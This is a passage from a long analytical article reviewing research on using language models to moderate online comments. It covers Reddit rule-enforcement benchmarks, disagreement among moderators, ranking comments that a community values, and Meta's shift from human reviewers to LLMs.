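Kumar and colleagues also tested how well models detect toxicity without community rules. They took 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic according to the median of five human ratings, and asked each model for a toxicity score from 1 to 10. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 73% right, GPT-3 got 71% and Google's Gemini Pro got 70%. Perspective, the classifier that Jigsaw is now shutting down, got 66% at its best threshold.

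The researchers suggested that larger models might have reached a plateau on this task. The plateau may be due as much to the labels as to the models, because people disagree about what is toxic. When two raters reread 100 of GPT-4's false positives, they agreed with GPT-4 on 28.

### Fine-tuned small models against prompted large ones

GPT-3.5 was given each community's rules but no examples of its moderators' decisions. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested how much training on such examples helps. From the same collection of removals, they took 10,000 comments from each of 15 communities, half of them removed by moderators. They fine-tuned three small open models on 8,000 comments per community and tested them on the rest. The large models, including GPT-4o, received the rules and the preceding comment but no fine-tuning.

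The best small model, Mistral NeMo, agreed with moderators on 77.9% of comments, and GPT-4o agreed on 65.8%. Nearly all of the gap comes from a difference in recall, which was 77.7% for Mistral NeMo and 44.7% for GPT-4o. The large models had higher precision, with the best of them about 8 points above the best small model. The researchers therefore recommend large models for removing comments automatically and small ones for filling the moderation queue.

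Neither GPT-4o nor Mistral NeMo should delete comments without review, despite the recommendation to let large models remove them, because most of their flags would be wrong at a realistic rate of violations. GPT-4o's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 14% of acceptable comments. On a forum where 5% of comments break a rule, only about one in seven of its flags would be right. Mistral NeMo would catch far more violations, and about one in six of its flags would be right.

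Fine-tuning also taught the small models the moderators' quirks. On r/changemyview, they wrongly flagged more short comments than GPT-4o did, including "Very succinctly stated", a reply to a comment of more than 300 words. They also flagged comments that contained little more than the community's symbol for a changed mind. Moderators had often removed such comments but had left these up, and the researchers concluded that they had missed them.

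A community that fine-tunes an open model can at least keep it unchanged. Zhan and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-4o's May and August 2024 releases and found that recall dropped from 55.7% to 44.7%. A forum that moved from the May release to the August one with the same prompt would have caught about a fifth fewer rule-breaking comments. Kumar and colleagues found a similar drop in 2023, when median recall fell from 63% to 40% between two releases of GPT-3.5.

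New communities have no removals to train on. Zhan and colleagues tested models fine-tuned for other communities. The best of these beat the best large model by 11.6 points on r/askscience and 6.5 points on r/IAmA. However, they chose the best models after seeing the results, and similarity in topic or rules rarely predicted which model would transfer well, so a new forum would have to guess which one to use.

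### The criteria moderators never wrote down

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) investigated what fine-tuned models learn that the rules leave out. Using the same removals, they trained a separate model for each community to judge comments from fragments of their text. They could then score how strongly a single phrase predicted removal, and compare scores across communities to find where one is unusually strict.

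In r/Games, place names such as "San Francisco" predicted removal much more strongly than in other communities, which suggests that moderators there are strict about staying on topic. The names of some games and companies were also much stronger predictors there. When the researchers read the comments, they found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which would be hard to predict from rules such as "be civil" or "no low-quality comments".

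The team also compared prompts for ChatGPT using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when given the official rules, while a fine-tuned version of BERT, a much older and smaller language model, scored 0.81. The name-only prompt asked whether the comment would be deleted, while the prompt with the rules asked whether they prohibited it. A model familiar with Reddit may do better on the first question, because moderators delete things that their rules don't mention.

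Training a model on past moderation decisions is also risky. In a test with 50 generated harmless comments containing the word "mod", 16 of 60 community models flagged every one. In 16% of communities, removed comments containing that word outnumbered surviving ones in the data by at least nine to one. The sample exaggerates this imbalance because half of it is removals, but a model trained on it would still learn to delete a polite question to the moderators.

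### Tests from 2026

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder task. Its dataset contains 13,371 pairs of comments from 1,989 Reddit communities. In each pair, a moderator had publicly said that one comment broke a particular rule, while the other came from the same discussion and had no reply from a moderator. The model is given all the community's rules and must pick the broken one or answer that none was broken. A program that always answers "none" scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 57.7% at best, even when given the whole discussion. It scored 69% on civility rules and 63% on self-promotion, but it did worse than always answering "none" on rules about evidence (47%), relevance (44%) and low effort (43%).

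The test is stricter than a forum would be, because it counts naming the wrong rule as a complete failure. In r/santamonica, one user told another "You must work for Dell" and added an insult about the man. The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills, while GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respect. Either rule would justify removal. GPT-5.2 also found violations in 28% of acceptable comments, which is harder to excuse. Some of those comments may have been borderline, because the researchers favoured low-scoring ones from the same arguments.

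OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models may score better on civility than GPT-5.2, but they would also have to guess a community's unwritten standards.

Small trained models can learn to use a rule list they have not seen. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained one to read a community's full list and pick the rule a comment broke. Much of their data came from Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit with public moderation logs, so they could recover the rules in force when each removal happened. In training they shuffled and renumbered the rules and sometimes deleted one, to keep the model from memorising the list. The model scored lower on communities and rules kept out of training, but still beat earlier trained models in nearly every category.

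The model's most common mistake was passing a comment that broke a rule, but it reliably caught doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Samory and colleagues recommend using it to help moderators, not to replace them. They sampled acceptable comments at random from each community, which is an easier test than PluRule's pairs from a single argument.

Real comments may also break several rules at once, and different forums allow different things. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on both problems. On texts that mostly contained several violations, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an F1 of 0.79 when every violation counted equally, but only 0.54 when every category counted equally, because it missed rare kinds of violation. This hardly matters for a forum that only wants to remove the comment, but it matters more if the software also tells the commenter what to fix.

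Dong and colleagues wrote rules for four imaginary sites and allowed everything the rules didn't forbid. The rules allowed general insults in an esports chat but not in a shopping site's reviews. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the reviews and 0.51 on the chat, apparently because it kept flagging rude messages that the chat's rules allowed.

These scores partly measure agreement between models. Three LLMs, two of which were also among the models tested, labelled the texts, and people settled the cases where all three disagreed. Another LLM had made many of the texts by joining shorter ones together.

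Longer reasoning did not consistently help either. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-v3.1's score on the changing rules rose from 0.60 to 0.65, but GLM-4.5's fell from 0.57 to 0.55, and both models did worse on multiple violations. In PluRule, GPT-5.2 did not perform significantly differently at high and low reasoning settings. A forum should therefore test whether reasoning helps before paying for it.

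*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) is the clearest test of giving models past decisions. It tested two fast models, Jev and Laya, which return a choice and a probability instead of writing an answer. Each model was given a full list of rules, then the same list plus the five most similar past cases and their outcomes. The table gives the share of comments for which the model picked exactly the right rule or correctly found no violation.

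| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and past cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest PluRule communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule test set, all communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy, 41 categories | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev improved in all three tests, and Laya gained little on Reddit. Jev's gain was smaller in the second row because only 861 of the 1,989 communities have any cases in PluRule's training data, so there was nothing to retrieve for about 40% of the test pairs. If the whole improvement came from the other 60%, the gain on those pairs was closer to 9 points than 5.

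Jev also outputs a confidence score with each verdict, which a forum could use to decide which verdicts a person should check. In the six large communities, Jev's confidence was at least 0.8 on 45% of comments, and 79.5% of those verdicts were correct. Across all communities, only 67.6% of its confident verdicts were correct. Jev did much better on Bluesky posts that people had labelled safe or unsafe, where 72% of its verdicts were confident and 94.3% of those were correct. A forum could perhaps automate part of the work of sorting safe posts from unsafe ones, but not the choice among a community's own rules.

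### Whether it is enough to give a model the rules

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a forum cannot hand over moderation to a language model just by pasting its policy into a prompt. They ran no experiment, but the results above are relevant to most of their argument.

They first object that a prompt does not bind a model the way a line of code binds a program. Wording can change the verdicts, and the developer's own instructions take priority over the forum's. When Kumar and colleagues added Reddit's site-wide etiquette to the prompt, or told GPT-3.5 to think step by step, agreement changed by at most two points in the three communities they tried. But when they removed the definition of "toxic" from the toxicity prompt, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 84% to 13%. Omitting a definition seems to do far more harm than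 rephrasing the instructions, and changing the model's version can do as much harm as either. The esports chat supports the worry about priority, since the forum's permission competes there with the caution that developers train into their models. A commenter can also address text to the moderating model to try to change its verdict.

Neumann and colleagues also rightly stress context, because the same words mean different things in different places. But giving GPT-5.2 the full discussion, the original post and its images improved its PluRule score by less than 3 points. The context that a model lacks is mostly knowledge of how the community has treated similar comments before.

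Moderators build up that knowledge by discussing hard cases, which is what Neumann and colleagues most fear losing. The results for Jev and the fine-tuned models support their view of how much the knowledge matters, but also suggest that software can use a good deal of it. The choice of examples probably makes a difference. Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o two or four random past decisions and saw little or no consistent gain, whereas Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the most similar ones. The two teams used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

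Their last concern is who ends up deciding what a rule means. If a model misreads a rule, moderators may rewrite it until the model applies it as intended, and members must then follow rules worded to suit the model. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, so the model applies a different text from the one members read. None of the experiments tests whether this happens. Most treat moderators' past decisions as correct, even though moderators in the same community sometimes take opposite actions on the same comment.

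However, the removals in r/Games show that written rules were a poor guide to enforcement even before any model was involved. A model that applied the rules literally would at least enforce something members can read, and where it disagreed with the moderators, they would have to change either the rule or how they moderate.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people, because software cannot take responsibility for a removal. Better accuracy would not answer that objection, but moderators already let Automod delete comments without review and take responsibility for its settings themselves. They can do so because Automod is predictable in a way that a prompted model is not, even with trial runs and logs like those in Rules Hub.

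Retrieving past cases also raises the question of control, because earlier moderators' decisions can influence the model's verdicts. Suppose a community's old moderators deleted every mention of "mod" and the new ones want to allow polite questions. They can add a sentence to the rules, but the model may still receive five old removals that conflict with it. The new moderators would have to notice that the old cases were influencing the verdicts and then delete those cases too.

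## Moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities: what happens when moderators disagree

Kumar and colleagues, like most researchers who test moderation models, marked a model wrong whenever it differed from the moderators' recorded decision. That is fair only if another moderator would have made the same decision. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where moderators disagreed. They collected five years of logs from 24 Reddit communities, covering about 4.3 million approvals and removals of 3.7 million comments. The 783 human moderators took 56% of these actions, and 67 automated moderators took the rest.

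Normally only a community's own moderators can read its log. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) describes how communities that want more openness invite a bot account as a read-only moderator, and the bot republishes the log publicly. All 24 communities had chosen to do this. Many are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, so their rates of disagreement may not hold for forums on less contentious topics, such as cycling.

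### How a comment counts as disputed

In the paper's example, Automod removes a comment because of a word filter, a human moderator restores it, and another human moderator removes it again. Alipour and colleagues call such a comment disputed because at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it. They treat the last action as the right answer because that decision persisted, so Automod counts as right here and the moderator who restored the comment as wrong. If a third human moderator had then restored the comment, restoring it would have counted as right.

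A dispute requires at least two moderators to review the same comment and disagree. A moderator who reverses their own removal does not create one. Neither does a comment that only one moderator reviewed, even if colleagues would have objected, so a team in which one person makes every decision would have no disputes.

Disputed cases account for 578,251 of the logged actions (13.5%), which the paper rounds to one in seven moderation cases. The share of comments is smaller because each disputed comment needs at least two actions. These actions can therefore cover at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or under 8%.

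According to the paper, 46% of disputed cases involve a bot, yet in 87% of disputed sequences a bot acted first and a human last. These figures can't both be true of the same set of cases. The 46% is probably the share of disputed *actions* that bots took, which would fit a typical dispute in which a bot and a person each act once.

### Bots remove, people restore

In 93% of the sequences that began with a bot and ended with a human, the bot removed the comment and a human approved it immediately afterwards. About 8% of all sequences were disputes between humans only. The remaining 5% ended with a bot, and the researchers set those aside as apparent configuration faults.

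Many of the reversed removals were keyword mistakes. Automod removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here", a joke about being European and poor, because "europoor" was in a racism filter. In r/KotakuInAction, a gaming community, it removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren".

The 93% figure describes only removals that led to a dispute, so it doesn't show that 93% of all bot removals were wrong. Suppose the bicycle forum's Automod removes 1,000 comments in a month, and moderators have time to check 100 of them and restore 60. Every dispute in the log is then a bot removal followed by a human approval, so the equivalent of the 93% is 100%, even though the moderators restored only 6% of what Automod removed. If they judged those 100 correctly, the share of wrong removals could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, because nobody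 checked the other 900.

Going by the published totals, human moderators restored roughly 235,000 comments that bots had removed, assuming that 289,000 comments were disputed and 81% of them (93% of 87%) followed this pattern. That is about one in eight of the roughly 1.9 million actions bots took. The overturned share of bot removals would be higher, since some of those actions were approvals.

The rate at which moderators reverse automated removals would not be an error rate. Some wrong removals stayed in place because no moderator reviewed them. In the political communities, for example, Automod removed a comment like "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot..." for containing "idiot", and moderators rarely reversed such removals. Some reversals also corrected no mistake. The disputed cases include a bot notice that moderators were "spam filtering all comments by default", so that a person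 could release the acceptable ones. The bot and the person both did what the community wanted, but the log looks the same as when a person corrects a bad filter.

The researchers excluded everything after 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, to avoid changes that language models might have brought to moderation. The bots in these logs were therefore mostly keyword tools. A language model would be unlikely to remove a comment by mistake because it contained "entrenched", but it could still wrongly remove comments for reasons that don't apply to keyword tools, and these logs can't show how often.

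### Which violations divide moderators

Moderators and bots can record a reason for an action, but only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had one that the researchers could interpret. Among those, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and about 5% of undisputed ones. If one case in seven is disputed overall, these shares imply that about a quarter of trolling cases were disputed. Brigading, in which people from one community go to another to manipulate its discussions, was also more common among disputed cases (8%), as were hate speech and harassment. Spam, comments consisting only of a link, and formatting faults were more common among undisputed cases.

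This difference has a lot to do with intent. Trolling means posting to provoke, so whether a comment is trolling depends on why its author wrote it. Someone who writes "nobody needs a helmet" on the bicycle forum may believe it or may want to start a fight, and the words are the same either way. Identifying brigading depends on knowing where the commenter came from and who came with them, which is rarely clear from the comment. Two careful moderators can easily guess differently about intent or origin, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether a title is too long.

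In 11,587 cases where one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But 51 days is a small gap among moderators whose join dates span 13 years, and seniority may simply make people more willing to overrule others.

### Six language models on disputed and undisputed cases

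To test language models, the researchers sampled 1,000 cases from each community, half disputed and half undisputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals in each half. They gave six models each comment with its community's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two outcomes were equally common.

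| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The models did no better than guessing when human moderators disagreed with one another. They did almost as well on disputes between a moderator and a bot as on undisputed human decisions, which suggests that a model reading the whole comment could avoid some of the keyword tools' mistakes. The models' low scores on undisputed bot decisions are harder to interpret. The bots may have acted on something outside the text, or they may have made mistakes that nobody corrected.

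Scores of about 0.6 on undisputed human decisions are poor too. One reason is that every comment in this test had attracted a moderator's attention, including the approved ones. Samory had already found that approved comments resemble removed ones, with similar swearing and anger. He trained a simple classifier to tell removed comments from comments no moderator had reviewed, and it was 74% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 58% on removed versus approved comments, and it would have removed more than half of the approved ones. Kumar and colleagues used comments that had merely stayed up as their acceptable examples, so their test was probably easier than the decisions moderators face in the queue.

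Alipour and colleagues also compared Llama 70B's verdicts with individual human decisions in disputed cases. They estimated that it matched about 53% of removals and 49% of approvals. Match rates varied more between communities, with typical rates ranging from 46% to 60%.

In the published version of the paper, Alipour and colleagues call further work on the models "unpromising", arguing that disputed cases are inherently harder. Their evidence is a measure of how much a comment's text helps a trained classifier predict the outcome. For example, the classifier gave a comment ending "it was a good experiment" only about a 7% chance of removal, but moderators had removed it. By this measure, disputes among humans were harder than undisputed human decisions, while disputes with bots were easier.

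But the classifier was RoBERTa, a small older model, and it saw only the comment. A better model that also saw the thread and the author's history might handle some of these cases easily. GPT-5 Mini and the other models in the test are also well behind the best current ones. The better argument for a limit is that no model can agree with both moderators when two people who know the community still reach opposite decisions.

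### A single decision as the right answer

That limit applies to every accuracy figure that treats one moderator's decision as the truth, and audits of moderators give some idea of its size. In a test reported in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, 2023), four of the community's moderators judged 134 past comments, two to each comment, and had not handled most of them before. They disagreed with each other on 14% of the comments and with the recorded decision 26% of the time. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, knew of only one other direct audit, in which moderators of another large discussion community disagreed on 23% of 222 comments.

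Suppose that each comment has a right answer, the one most of the moderators would give, and that errors are independent from one decision to the next. Two moderators who are each wrong 7.6% of the time will then disagree on 14% of comments. For them to differ from the recorded decisions on 26%, those decisions must be wrong about 22% of the time. A model that was always right would score only 78% against them, and a model that improved from 80% to 90% right would appear to improve only from 67% to 73%.

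These numbers are only illustrative. The 134 comments included many that users had reported or moderators had removed, so disagreement over ordinary comments is probably rarer. Moderators' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. A fine-tuned model can score above the limit by learning to repeat them. The models that copied moderators' quirks in Zhan and colleagues' test did this to some extent.

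Researchers can avoid the problem by discarding disputed comments, as Samory did, but the resulting score applies only to the easier ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 language models agreed much less with a human coder on texts that had divided other coders. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models on social media posts and found that larger models tended to do best on posts that people agreed on, but often did worse than medium-sized ones on posts that people disagreed on. A forum that chose its model by its score on clear cases could therefore pick one that does worse on the disputed comments in its queue.

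A more informative test compares the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted Reddit rules into 12 categories and matched the majority of three human coders 67% of the time. It scored 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the human coders averaged 0.65 with one another. So the model was close to the human level on a task that people also found hard.

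A moderation system's score can also depend heavily on whose decisions count as correct. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared three sets of judgements on ten real comments from AOL, the news site. The site's automated system and its paid moderators agreed on six. When 863 registered users judged the same comments, their verdicts matched the system's 65% of the time and the paid moderators' 54%. If the users' verdicts count as correct, the software looks more accurate than the professionals, though ten comments are too few to show that this holds generally.

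Koshy and colleagues built Venire to find cases moderators would disagree on before one of them decides alone. It learns from a community's log how each moderator tends to decide, predicts how the team would split on a new comment, and recommends a panel when a split looks likely. Panel members see the existing votes only after casting their own. In a simulation on a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of the cases to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. When paid online workers applied r/changemyview's rule against rudeness, 60% of the cases had to go to panels to achieve this. With three votes per panel, that would mean 2.2 times as many decisions as letting one moderator handle each case, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. A forum could instead have two moderators independently judge a few hundred random items from the queue, and compare their rate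 of disagreement with the model's.

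## A test on 75,000 Reddit comments: can a model recognise what a community values?

Many comments make a forum worse without even arguably breaking a rule. Willison (2024) quotes Daniel Gackle, who moderates the technology forum Hacker News as dang. Gackle wrote that February that spam could kill the site if it grew by orders of magnitude, but that low-quality comments are "by far the harder problem". He meant "lame and/or mean comments by otherwise good users" who don't realise what they are doing, rather than comments from bad actors, which he said users flag well.

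A filter for low quality could check whether a comment is civil, whether it is relevant to the thread, or whether this community would find it worth reading. On the bicycle forum, "M10 x 1, you donut, and yes, you can recut it" is rude but answers the question. "Great question, bikes can be tricky, so take your time!" is polite and relevant, but nobody gains anything by reading it. dang once faulted a Hacker News user for "generic/shallow objections" to somebody's creative work, and an objection can be shallow even when it is courteous and relevant.

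*Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) cites a survey in which people described constructive comments as civil, relevant, specific and backed by evidence. It also cites research finding that constructive comments are more likely to express disagreement and less likely to hedge, so a filter that favoured agreeable comments would remove some constructive ones.

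### How the benchmark defines a valued comment

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested whether software can tell what a particular community finds worth reading. They used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities devoted to gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Half were labelled HIGH, meaning that their score (upvotes minus downvotes) was above the 95th percentile for their community, and half LOW, meaning below the 70th percentile. The researchers left out the comments in between, which makes the two groups easier to separate than comments on a live forum. An appendix describes LOW as the bottom 30%, which would make the test easier still.

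The LOW category includes the lame comments that worry dang, but also thousands of decent comments that few people saw. The benchmark excludes comments that had been deleted or removed. The benchmark therefore measures whether software can find comments to highlight, and is much weaker evidence of whether software can find comments to hide.

Each model saw the comment by itself, then with the community's name and description, and then with the parent comment as well. The table gives the AUROC for ranking HIGH comments above LOW ones.

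| Model | Comment only | With community description | With description and parent comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The parent comment helped the fine-tuned models most. The community description added little for any model, evidently because a line or two about what a community discusses doesn't show what its members enjoy.

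The best result, 0.74, came from ModernBERT, a small encoder (a model that classifies text but does not write it) fine-tuned separately for each community. It combined the comment's text with measurements such as sentiment and readability. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 0.69 when trained for each community.

An AUROC of 0.74 is still low for practical use. Out of 10,000 comments on a live forum, 500 would be HIGH, 7,000 LOW and 2,500 in between. If the model's scores follow the bell curves used earlier, a threshold that caught half of the HIGH comments would also pick out about 1,270 LOW ones, so fewer than one pick in six would be HIGH. That is better than the one in 20 expected from choosing at random, and it might be enough to suggest comments for a moderator to feature, but it would be a very poor basis for removing the rest.

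### Civility is a poor guide to value

The researchers also used Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, to rank comments from least to most toxic. This ranking scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance, so of two comments, the one rated more toxic was a little more likely to be the valued one. The result covers only milder rudeness, because moderators had already removed the worst comments. Within that range, a toxicity score would not help a forum find its best comments.

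Communities also reward different things. The researchers analysed a model that used measurable properties of the text to see which features predicted approval. Supportive, polite language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in the advice communities, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics. Writing in the first person helped in advice communities, where personal experience is useful, and hurt in science and question-and-answer communities. Asking questions hurt in advice communities and helped in the other two.

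These differences suggest, as the researchers argue, that each community needs its own model, but the separate models scored only slightly higher, at 0.74 against 0.73 for one ModernBERT trained on all 15 communities together. The comparison somewhat understates the value of local training, since the shared model had about 15 times as many examples. A forum with few past comments could still reasonably start with a model trained on other communities' votes, at least if those communities resemble its own.

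### What the prompted models missed

Goyal and colleagues read 150 mistakes that GPT-4o made when it was shown only the comment and told to reason step by step. It often treated short or witty comments as low-effort and casual swearing as unprofessional. In gaming communities it rejected in-jokes and memes as irrelevant, although members valued them as shared references. It also misread sarcasm. In expert communities such as r/AskHistorians it sometimes approved comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Some replies made no sense without the thread.

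Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's AUROC slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56, and GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, did worst of the three prompted models. The researchers' explanation is that the task depends on knowing a community's norms, which a model has to learn from examples. That seems right for in-jokes. The reasoning prompt began by asking what the community typically values, and a model that answers "helpful, detailed contributions" for a gaming forum will then reason towards the wrong verdict. But GPT-5-mini is also a small model, so its size may explain its poor score as much as its reasoning does.

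According to the paper, models with the simplest prompts discarded over 80% of the comments that communities valued. This can't be true of all three models, because one that recognises less than 20% of valued comments cannot have an F1 above 0.33, even if every comment it picks is correct. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.41, so it must have recognised at least a quarter of them. GPT-5-mini's F1 of 0.20 is consistent with the claim.

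The prompt probably caused some of this strictness. The models had to say whether a comment would be in the top 5% of upvotes, but half of the test comments were. A model that took the question literally would answer HIGH about once in 20 times and miss most of the valued comments. Prompts that asked for reasoning, or supplied a psychological framework of human values, cut the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points. With these prompts, the models answered HIGH more often but were not much better at telling the two groups apart.

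The prompted models' AUROC is also hard to compare with the encoders'. The prompted models answered only HIGH or LOW, so their AUROC is the average of the share of HIGH comments they caught and the share of LOW comments they correctly labelled LOW. A model that labels few comments HIGH scores badly even if those labels are mostly right. GPT-4o's best AUROC (0.62), combined with its F1 of 0.44, implies that it caught about 30% of HIGH comments and wrongly labelled about 6% of LOW comments HIGH. On the bell-curve assumption, an encoder with an AUROC of 0.74 would wrongly label about 8% of LOW comments HIGH at a threshold that also caught 30% of HIGH comments.

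This reconstruction relies on rounded averages, and GPT-4o had the parent comment as extra context. But the reconstruction suggests that much of the gap between 0.62 and 0.74 may reflect how the models were asked. A fairer test would ask prompted models for a score from 1 to 100.

### Votes as a measure of quality

Goyal and colleagues treat votes as a sign of community approval, and acknowledge that visibility, timing and bandwagon effects distort them. If two equally good answers are posted an hour and a day after a thread starts, the first may end up HIGH and the second LOW. A model that reads only the text can't predict that difference. These distortions limit the achievable score, as moderators' inconsistent decisions do, and nobody knows how far above 0.74 the limit lies.

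In a 2011 *Ask HN* post, Hacker News's founder, Paul Graham (pg), described the site's decline as mean or dumb comments that "get massively upvoted". He later suggested that the problem might be easier to attack through votes than through comments. *HotComment* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which constructiveness and quality of reasoning often did not match likes and replies.

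Software that relies on votes can add to the advantage of comments that are already popular. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied Reddit Answers, the site's AI search feature, which picks comments from across Reddit and combines them into one reply. They asked it 10,000 questions, three times each. Half of the comments it selected were posted within 1.2 hours of the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for comments it didn't select. The typical selected comment scored higher than 91% of comments in the same thread. Only 0.53% of selected comments scored zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments.

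Like GPT-4o in the benchmark, Reddit Answers favoured formal writing and passed over personal experience. Popularity and position in the thread explained only about a third of its bias against personal experience. Voters shared that bias in the threads Reddit Answers retrieved, which came from thousands of communities, but first-person writing did well in the benchmark's three advice communities. The two results need not conflict, because the studies covered different communities and used different measures.

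*The Language of Approval* (2025) describes models for 100 Reddit communities that judge a comment using only what is known when it is posted, so a forum can highlight promising comments while votes are still coming in. This could give late comments a fairer chance. But the models learn from past votes, so they would also learn to promote the mean and dumb comments that Graham complained about.

The benchmark's comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and communities' tastes may have changed since. The models tested by prompting are also much weaker than today's, and the researchers say newer ones could give different results.

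*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested a wider range of models, 17 in all, though none of the newest, on Reddit data up to September 2025. Each model was given a profile of a community and about four comments, and had to pick the one the community preferred, again judged by votes. Random guessing would score about 25%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 40%, GPT-4o 39% and Grok-4 37%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored only 32%, but the study limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off its reasoning. Models did better when given raw conversations from the community than when given a summary, and worse on small communities than on popular ones. Prompting would therefore help small forums least, and they also have the least data for fine-tuning.

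### Detecting comments that are off topic

Relevance looks easier to judge than value because a model can compare a comment with its thread. Older software struggled with this comparison. *Single-Pass, Adaptive Natural Language Filtering* (2017) explains that a news article of 500 to 2,000 words was too short for a program to learn a topic from, and that nobody could write rules in advance for topics that kept changing. A language model doesn't have to learn the topic from the article or rely on such rules, because its training already covered the vocabulary of many topics, including specialist terms such as "derailleur".

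The results on relevance rules are less encouraging, but the tests were small. In the test by Kachwala and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 44% on relevance rules, below the 50% that a program gets by never flagging anything, and 51% on a separate group of on-topic rules. Mazzoni and Failla report 33 pairs of comments for relevance, 34 for on-topic and 21 for low effort, compared with 467 for civility. With only 66 comments on relevance, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so we can't conclude that GPT-5.2 was worse than that program. Its relevance score is still far below its score on civility.

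When Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev similar past cases, its score rose from 38% to 47% for on-topic rules and from 44% to 45% for relevance, and stayed at 38% for low effort. These changes are also within the margin of error.

These pairs, each taken from a single discussion, were probably harder to judge than ordinary off-topic comments. A model should have little trouble recognising that a sourdough recipe doesn't belong in a thread about bicycle parts. Digressions are more difficult because some forums value them highly. For example, a member might answer a question about hanger threads with the history of French threading standards.

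## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

Reddit has published no error rates for Rules Hub, but Meta has published some for Facebook and Instagram, which moderate comments at the largest scale. People post hundreds of billions of items there every quarter, including comments, and Meta removes hundreds of millions. Meta's models apply one rulebook, the Community Standards, to everyone, so they do not have to work out what thousands of separate communities expect. But they must apply it in almost every language, and even a tiny error rate affects millions of people.

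### From testing to half of the review requests

For years Meta used classifiers to find spam and abuse and paid companies such as Accenture to provide human reviewers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In December 2025 Meta was still testing LLMs, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). In one test, LLMs detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than either its existing software or its reviewers. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems "over the next few years", once they consistently did better than its current methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. People would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

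In June the *Financial Times* reported that LLMs had replaced humans for about half of review requests, and that Meta wanted to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90% by the end of 2026. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies the target to nearly all of Meta's content decisions. But heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarise the same report, limit it to certain types of content.

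Half of the review requests is also much less than half of all decisions. The Oversight Board, a panel of 21 human-rights experts that Meta set up to review its moderation, notes in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that software already made most decisions before the LLMs arrived. The LLMs are replacing people on cases that older software didn't decide, which are probably harder than average.

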